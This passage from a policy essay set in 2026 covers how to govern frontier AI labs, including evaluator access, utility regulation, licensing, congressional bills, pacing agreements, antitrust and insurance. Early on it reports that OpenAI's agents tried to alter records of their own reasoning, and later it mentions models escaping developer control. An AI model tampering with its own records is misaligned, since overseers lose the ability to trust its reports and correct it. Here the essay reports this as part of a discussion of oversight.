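| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR has | More limited rights to publish |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | A scope agreed with each evaluator | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

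Evaluators with this kind of access can criticize a lab in public. For its critical review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the report's public version. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions.

Redactions are a small problem if readers can tell whether they matter. In its study of four companies, METR stated that it had disclosed every omission that was important to its conclusions. Delays may be worse, because if a lab starts using a stronger model every two months, a report that comes out three months late describes a model the lab has already replaced.

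Evaluators who have access can still miss problems. Gioino reports that Chan called the AI tools investigators used to review the records of OpenAI's agents "super, super unreliable", and that Chan's colleague Sam Manning said the agents had tried to alter records of their own reasoning. A lab could probably also mislead its evaluators by steering them toward the wrong models or answering their questions narrowly.

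Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But the law requires a bank to admit its examiners, and their agency can punish it. METR's staff depend on Anthropic's continued agreement, and they cannot stop a release. At present, a lab that expelled its evaluators would alarm customers, investors and some of its own researchers, and a rival that kept its evaluators could take advantage of that. A dominant lab would have less to fear from these groups or from rivals, so it could let the agreement lapse or narrow its scope.

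The evaluators are probably the check on Anthropic that is most useful to outsiders now, and among the easiest for a dominant lab to remove. A long contract could protect them for a few years. After that, they would need a legal right of access, which Congress was considering in late 2026 but had not enacted.

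## Licensing and utility regulation for a concentrated market

Even with a legal right of access, evaluators inside a lab can only watch and report. If one or two developers kept a lasting lead, a government might also want to control what they charge, whom they serve and which models they release. Governments have long used utility regulation to control prices and service for electricity and telephones. For safety, they use licensing, which requires a company to get permission before it builds or sells something dangerous.

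### When one supplier is cheapest

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Suppose a frontier model costs $10 billion to develop and $20 a year to run for each of 500 million users. A single lab would spend $20 billion in the first year, or $40 per user. Two labs that each developed a model and served half the users would together spend $30 billion, or $60 per user. Splitting up the single lab would therefore waste $10 billion on developing a second model, but the lab could overcharge its users if it were left alone.

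The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in 2023 that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly. They wanted competition authorities to stop a leader from extending its monopoly into products built on its models, and regulators to set quality standards, including for safety, because the leader would no longer face competitive pressure. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they described fierce competition among developers but warned that economies of scale could still tip the market. A RAND study that year examined whether foundation models meet the conditions for natural monopoly and how governments could respond if so.

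The frontier AI market of December 2026 doesn't yet look like a natural monopoly. Three labs have each paid for their own frontier models, and much of their computing power goes to serving customers, which costs more as use grows. That could change if training becomes too expensive for three companies to afford.

The reason a lab is ahead also matters. Utility regulation accepts the monopoly and limits the harm it does, which makes sense if having a single supplier is cheapest. If a lab leads because of a secret method or long contracts, a government could instead make it license the method or shorten the contracts.

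### What a utility regulator controls

American regulators have usually limited a utility's profit by adding up its running costs, allowing a fixed return on the capital it has invested, and setting prices to cover the total. A similar limit on AI labs would prevent overcharging and reduce the profit from winning the race. Labs would have less reason to hurry, but only if they expected the limit while they were still competing.

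A utility usually has a duty to serve every customer in its area on the same published terms. A similar duty would stop a dominant lab from punishing a company by cutting off its access to AI. But it would also prevent some kinds of restraint, such as Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos to a few dozen organizations first. The duty would need exceptions for safety, and a lab might use them to turn away a competitor.

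Regulators can also separate a company's monopoly from its other businesses. The 1956 settlement that made AT&T license its patents also kept it largely out of unregulated markets. Separation could stop a lab from favoring its own coding tool over tools from companies that build on its models. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed in 2024 that the United States apply separation and equal-access rules to AI and provide public alternatives. Separating a lab's sales from its internal use of models for research would be much harder, since the lab uses its current models to build the next ones.

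None of these controls requires anyone to check whether a model is dangerous.

### Why a guaranteed return leads to overbuilding

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a firm with a regulated return on capital tends to use too much capital. Suppose a regulator allows a lab to earn 10% a year on its capital, while its investors would accept 8%. The table compares two ways the lab can serve its customers, ignoring wear on the equipment.

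| | Fewer chips, more staff | More chips, fewer staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital invested | $50 billion | $60 billion |
| Running costs per year | $3.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| True yearly cost, with capital at 8% | $7.0 billion | $7.3 billion |
| What customers pay, with capital at 10% | $8.0 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Owners' gain above the 8% they require | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion |

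Using more chips wastes $300 million a year, but the lab prefers it because its owners gain 2% on every dollar of capital. The incentive disappears if the regulator allows exactly the 8% return that investors require, but regulators can only estimate that figure. Studies of electric companies have disagreed about the size of the effect.

An electric company that overbuilds mainly wastes money, but an AI lab that overbuilt would have extra computing power, which it could use to train stronger models sooner. Profit regulation could therefore speed up the development a government wanted to slow, unless the government also limited how the lab used its chips.

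Guaranteed returns could still fund safety work, much as telephone bills funded research at Bell Labs. If the regulator lets the lab recover $1 billion in safety researchers' salaries from customers, the owners neither lose nor gain by hiring them. If the lab instead buys $1 billion of chips to monitor its models, the owners gain $20 million a year. The lab would then favor safety work that needs hardware, even if other safety work would be more useful.

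A regulator could correct this by requiring a minimum budget for safety research, or by letting the lab earn a return on it. Some American states already let electric companies earn a return on programs that help customers save energy. Someone would still have to judge the quality of the research, because the lab would recover its costs even if the work achieved nothing.

Another method, which Britain adopted for British Telecom in 1984, is to cap prices for several years and let the firm keep any savings. This removes the reason to overbuild, but a lab that cut $1 billion a year from testing would also keep that money until the next review. The method that encourages overbuilding may therefore be better for a government that cares most about safety, even though it wastes more.

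### Approval before training and release

Under approval regulation, a company cannot sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme for frontier AI based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft:

1. A company that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing applies for permission. It describes the model, its timetable and the capabilities it expects, and the regulator verifies its safety and security measures.
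2. The regulator monitors training. Meanwhile it lists the requirements for legal release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the regulator checks the results of those experiments against its requirements.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for using it and the precautions that must continue after release.

The regulator can refuse permission to train a model as well as permission to sell it. The power to refuse training matters most for a dominant lab that keeps its strongest models internal.

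American drug regulation shows why deadlines matter. In 1937, a medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people, and Congress responded with a 1938 law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety. But the law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject a drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, in a framework that relies on CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, a required check would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Suppose a regulator can properly examine eight of the twelve models that labs finish in a year. The other four will wait if every model needs approval, or come out unexamined if labs can release a model unless the regulator objects in time.

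*Certified Safe* says aircraft certification has an excellent record, but engineers know far more about why aircraft fail than about why AI models do. The paper lists writing complete requirements, and designing experiments to test them, among its main challenges. It also warns that a computing threshold might not separate dangerous models from safe ones, and that companies might use unapproved models internally. The incidents of 2026 made the concern about internal use more pressing. The threshold could also miss a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers, since it may need much less computing to match that model.

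### From voluntary review to a licence in practice

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. The order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). A model that crosses the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Companies can then submit it for government review up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

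The order explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence. Lawfare reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for review, and that the White House canceled its signing after calls from technology leaders, including Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Some critics feared that a voluntary review would become a mandatory licence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) noted that the order rejected an "FDA for AI" but created a government test of whether a model had become dangerous, which such an agency would need.

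Ten days after the signing, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had limited at officials' request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that the order had in effect created an involuntary approval system. That description seems fair, since a company that refused a request could expect the same treatment as Anthropic.

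The system binds companies as a licence would, but it lacks the usual licensing procedures. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, J. Benton Heath (2026) criticizes the order for relying on broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking. A company cannot design a model to meet requirements it has not seen, and it has little basis for an appeal. Conner adds that outsiders don't know whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model.

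The administration has since gone further. By early December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft. None is law. The table also includes the first version of the FRONTIER Act because much more detail is available on it than on the revised version.

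| Proposal | What triggers review | Power to block | State law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 order | A classified test of hacking ability, with voluntary review | None in the order, but officials have used export controls and requests | Unaffected by a voluntary review |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Training with more than 10²⁶ calculations; continuing outside assessment only for the biggest developers | Commerce Department can suspend a model if a catastrophe is imminent | Overrides state rules on frontier AI safety |
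| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation of advanced models by independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models | Stronger state laws stay |
| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | No release without approval | Stronger state laws stay |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Planned internal or external use of a frontier model | Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | Stronger state laws stay |
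| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation of a lab and its models | Only a court can block a model, if serious harm is imminent | Overrides state frontier AI laws and bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the first of these bills on July 23 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's rules would be stricter for larger developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside organization to assess it continually.

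Those assessors would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This standard could allow a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one. The Secretary would need a fresh finding to renew the 90-day order, and would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer requested one. No other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophe, so the government could not have repeated its June order to Anthropic on that ground.

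A developer that defied a suspension would pay up to $10 million per violation per day. That is about 5% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or half its average daily adjusted operating profit. Willful violations would also be crimes, and managers would probably fear prosecution more than the fine.

Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It comes closest to the approval scheme in *Certified Safe*. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) compared AI with social media, where Congress had let companies regulate themselves and failed.

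Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act draft to be the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside the labs and test models before any use, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to others. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most measures would start only after 18 months, or mid-2028 at the earliest, but an emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once. The draft has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, who wants developers to show they have "done their homework" before wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

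Anthropic's draft would make blocking a model much harder. The government would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The first version of the FRONTIER Act has similar thresholds, but it lets the Commerce Secretary act before a court reviews the decision.

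Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide whether to block a model without deferring to officials or evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to its developer and users. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, cites a critic's point that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state law.

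### Who should do the testing

Under the SAFE draft, the government would test models itself, while the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent organizations. Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves and lets labs pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the results. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

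An auditor's interest in keeping its clients would be a bigger problem in a concentrated market. An auditor with twenty clients can afford to lose one by publishing a harsh report. If there were only two frontier labs, an auditor that lost one as a client might lose half its income, and no payment rule would remove its interest in keeping that client. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. The case for government testing would be even stronger with one or two labs.

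### Whether licences protect incumbents

Many economists distrust licensing because it can shield existing firms from competition. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A firm with billions of dollars at stake will track the details of a rule, while each member of the public has too little at stake to do so. Regulatory agencies also depend on the industry for information, and their staff often come from it or later go to work for it.

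Licensing can also make entry more expensive. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a lab that earns $50 billion, but 10% for a newcomer that earns $500 million. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout warned that even June's voluntary review could become a gatekeeping system that favors incumbents and slows innovation.

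Others suspect the labs' motives. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge. OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models some years ago, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A lab might ask for licensing because it is worried about the danger, because it wants protection from competitors, or both, and we can't tell which from the request alone.

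Anthropic's leaked draft supports the wider worry about capture, since a leading company tried to write rules that would have restrained it less than the bill already before Congress. But it does not fit the simplest version of this objection, that a leading lab wants a high barrier to entry. Such a lab would be unlikely to propose letting evaluators certify themselves and requiring the government to get a court order. Hashim thinks Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from a hostile administration.

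Some safety advocates answer that companies should not write the rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. That freedom limits the damage from regulatory capture, because a company that had won over federal officials would still face regulators in California and New York. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from that month that would have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. By December, all three main bills left stronger state laws in place.

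Exempting small developers, as the July FRONTIER Act largely does, lowers the barrier to entry. It also leaves a gap in regulation, because a company with little revenue could still release a dangerous model, especially one copied cheaply from a leading lab.

The strength of the objection depends on the market. With three labs close together and cheaper rivals behind them, a badly designed licence could turn a brief lead into a lasting one. If one lab already had a lasting lead, a licence would do less to entrench it, and without a licence the lab would set its own safety rules. Regulatory capture would still be a danger in that case, because the lab would employ most of the people who understood its models.

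### A licence as something to lose

A licence that keeps rivals out protects a lab's market lead and raises its expected profits. The government can revoke it, unlike a secret method or a loyal customer base, so a licence can strengthen the deterrent effect of franchise value.

For Alder, the invented lab, the extra $1 billion from releasing a model a month early outweighed an expected loss of $500 million from a possible disaster. Suppose that releasing early now means skipping required tests, and that the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out and would then revoke Alder's licence. The expected loss is now $50 billion, so Alder waits. The regulator can also act before anyone is hurt, whereas Alder would have suffered the original loss only after a disaster.

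The threat of revocation works only if Alder believes it. If hospitals and the armed forces rely on its models, officials might revoke the licence in only one such case in 200. The expected loss from revocation then falls to $250 million. Adding the $500 million from the original risk brings the total to $750 million, which is less than the $1 billion gain, so Alder releases early.

A smaller penalty can deter more because officials are more likely to use it. If Alder makes $40 billion a year, a 90-day suspension costs it about $10 billion. A 10% chance of suspension is then an expected loss of $1 billion, which together with the original risk is enough to make Alder wait. Since a suspension does less harm when customers can switch to another supplier, a regulator has good reason to keep at least two in business.

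Profit regulation weakens this deterrent. If a utility regulator cut Alder's later profits to a tenth, losing its licence would cost Alder only a tenth as much, and the regulator would have to rely more on inspections and fines. Labs would also race to get licences if the government planned to issue only one or two. Licensing any developer that passes the same tests would give labs less reason to hurry, but each holder would lose less if its licence were revoked.

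## Common rules for a market of close rivals

The threat of losing a licence can make a lab more careful with each model, but it may not slow the race between labs. If no lab keeps a lead, a lab that slows down alone soon falls behind, and its rivals continue to create most of the danger.

### What one careful lab achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares one lab's restraint with a rule that binds every lab. Gan starts with three labs that each put half their computing power into capability research and together create a 75% risk of catastrophe. One lab then cuts its research to a fixed share of its computing power, and the other two choose their best response. The last column of the table shows the careful lab's chance of winning the prize, calculated with the paper's formulas. That chance was 33% before the lab slowed down.

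| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows down | Risk if all three adopt that share | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves | Careful lab's chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% | 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% | 19% |

Most of the benefit in the top row comes from the careful lab removing nearly all of its own third of the industry's danger, which alone would cut the risk to about 61%. The rivals' slower pace cuts it by only another four percentage points. In exchange, the careful lab gives up almost all chance of winning the prize.

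When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down too or speed up. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, but another month's head start may also improve their odds by more than before. For small changes, Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times the value each lab keeps without winning, where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is less. With two labs the cutoff is zero, so the rival always slows down a little. With three labs it is 3, which is the ratio Gan assumes, so a small slowdown gets no response. With four labs it is 8.

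In Gan's model, a promise by all three labs to adopt the 0.06% share would not hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it. But the labs in this model choose one pace for the whole race, so they cannot threaten to speed up if another lab cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such threats can sustain pacing if the danger is high enough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) believes that one lab can influence the others by example. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and writes that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He accepts that this works best for the leading lab, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that racing for first place makes other labs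 race too, and that a lab could set a good example from second place.

OpenAI announced embedded evaluators about a month after Anthropic did, which fits Amodei's account. But evaluators hardly slow a lab down, and rivals have much less reason to copy a practice that could make them fall behind.

### What the proposals of 2026 would limit

In July, employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow AI progress deliberately, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. They said no lab could do so alone because of "intense competitive pressure,"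 according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of AI development.

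Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by hurrying. The accord's audits could reduce risk by making labs do more safety work, but the labs would cancel part of the benefit by speeding up. If every lab raised safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, hurrying would be less dangerous, so each would also raise capability research's share from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed. Real labs would probably speed up less, because those shares would leave no computing power for customers, whose payments the labs need.

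Amodei's November plan would limit the speed of AI development by law. Developers would have to assess the risks of new models, accept tests and audits, and allow embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

The wait would delay a lab by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with older models. If a new model would double the pace of research, a 90-day wait would set a lab back by 45 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, which would set it back by a week under the same assumption. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the gap between those 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of commercial pressure.

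Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved its safeguards against misuse.

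Anthropic's rivals are only weeks behind, so a six-week delay could lose it first place. That makes the delay a more serious test of restraint than most of its earlier pauses. Google had given little sign that it would follow. Constantin notes that a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's recent leap to self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to slow.

On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. They called for shared safety standards and for limits, which could change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Labs could still race until they reached a limit on capability.

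Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. An equal delay keeps the labs in the same order, which benefits the leader. This hardly matters while the top labs are weeks apart, but if one lab were a year ahead, the same rule would help protect its lead.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

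The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. They judge most other agreements by whether they help competition more than they harm it. Even under that test, safety alone may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

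Felstead assesses four ways for labs to pause when tests find a dangerous model, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out in 2023.

| Arrangement | What the labs do | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pauses | Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause when a model fails | High, because it resembles a restriction on output |
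| Shared auditor | Each promises the same auditor that it will pause if any lab's model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests and an independent auditor would help |
| Legal requirement | They pause because the law makes them | None |

On September 18, subscribers to the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim the companies made an illegal agreement, mostly on September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three publicly supported it. The subscribers argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a lab slowing down by itself or to labs asking the government for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust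 laws*).

The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to prove that the companies had an agreement, since executives can praise the same proposal without committing to anything. But even a weak lawsuit may make companies more wary of discussing safety with one another.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers on the subject. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

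Regulators could issue guidance on which safety talks they would tolerate and still act against agreements on prices. A badly worded antitrust exemption from Congress might protect both. However, guidance doesn't bind the courts or stop customers from suing. A law that sets the same pace for every lab avoids the antitrust problem, because labs that obey it are not making an agreement with one another.

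### Making each lab pay for its own risk

A government could instead let the labs set their own pace and make each one pay for any harm it causes. In Gan's model, racing labs slow down considerably if each counts the losses it could cause its rivals. A lab that also expected to pay for harm to the public would have even more reason to slow down.

Liability fails when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. For example, Alder's later profits are worth $500 billion, so it could not pay for a $50 trillion disaster. Liability also fails if nobody can trace the harm to a particular lab, or if the disaster leaves no court to hear the case.

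Under compulsory insurance, a lab would pay for risk before anything went wrong. Suppose Alder must buy $200 billion of cover, and skipping tests raises its yearly chance of a claim from 0.1% to 0.3%. A fair premium would rise from $200 million to $600 million, so Alder would skip the tests only if they cost more than $400 million. But if the insurer cannot tell whether Alder ran the tests, it has to charge the same premium either way. Because the insurer pays for the damage, Alder may then be less careful than it would be without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

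According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to control risk outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, adjust its premium, or refuse to cover it unless it takes precautions. But some have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged companies to adopt superficial safety measures.

The jointly owned insurer that the paper proposes would cover catastrophes but not routine risks. A lab could not use an insurer it alone owned, since it would in effect be insuring itself. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

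Even together, a few labs could not cover a $50 trillion loss, so insurance would still leave most of the largest disasters unpaid for. Amodei wants safety regulation as well as liability, and does not think obeying an AI law should protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

### Developers outside the rule

An American rule would not bind developers in other countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

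A common rule gives the labs it covers a shared lead over everyone else. If the top three labs slowed down together, they could delay for about three months before the best open-weight model caught up, compared with a few weeks for one lab acting alone. They could delay longer if outsiders relied on copying their models.

The middle of the AI Futures Project's range for American labs' lead over China is six months. If each 90-day wait set those labs back by 45 days, four waits would use up that lead unless China slowed down too. Amodei proposes holding China back with tighter chip controls, through bills that Congress could include in its annual defense bill.

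Chip controls and a rule for the leading labs would both do little to prevent misuse of abilities that open models already have. The rule is more useful against loss of control, because it slows the development of the most capable and least understood models.

A leader could also offer outsiders something in return for restraint. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, countries that gave up nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In 2022, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager modeled similar deals in which a leader shares technology with a follower that agrees not to race. In some cases, a deal is possible only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

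An example shows how both limits can arise. Suppose the shared technology would bring the follower three months closer if it broke its promise. A follower two months behind could then overtake the leader, so the leader would refuse to share. A follower three years behind is no threat, so the leader has no reason to share. A follower nine months behind is close enough to be worth a deal, and it would still be six months behind if it cheated.

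In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on agreements that limited intermediate-range missiles. Scientific American reports that Anthropic thinks this would require the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Proving a slowdown may be harder than counting missiles, because a developer can train a model in the same data centers that serve its customers. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it would not let either country check how fast the other was developing AI.
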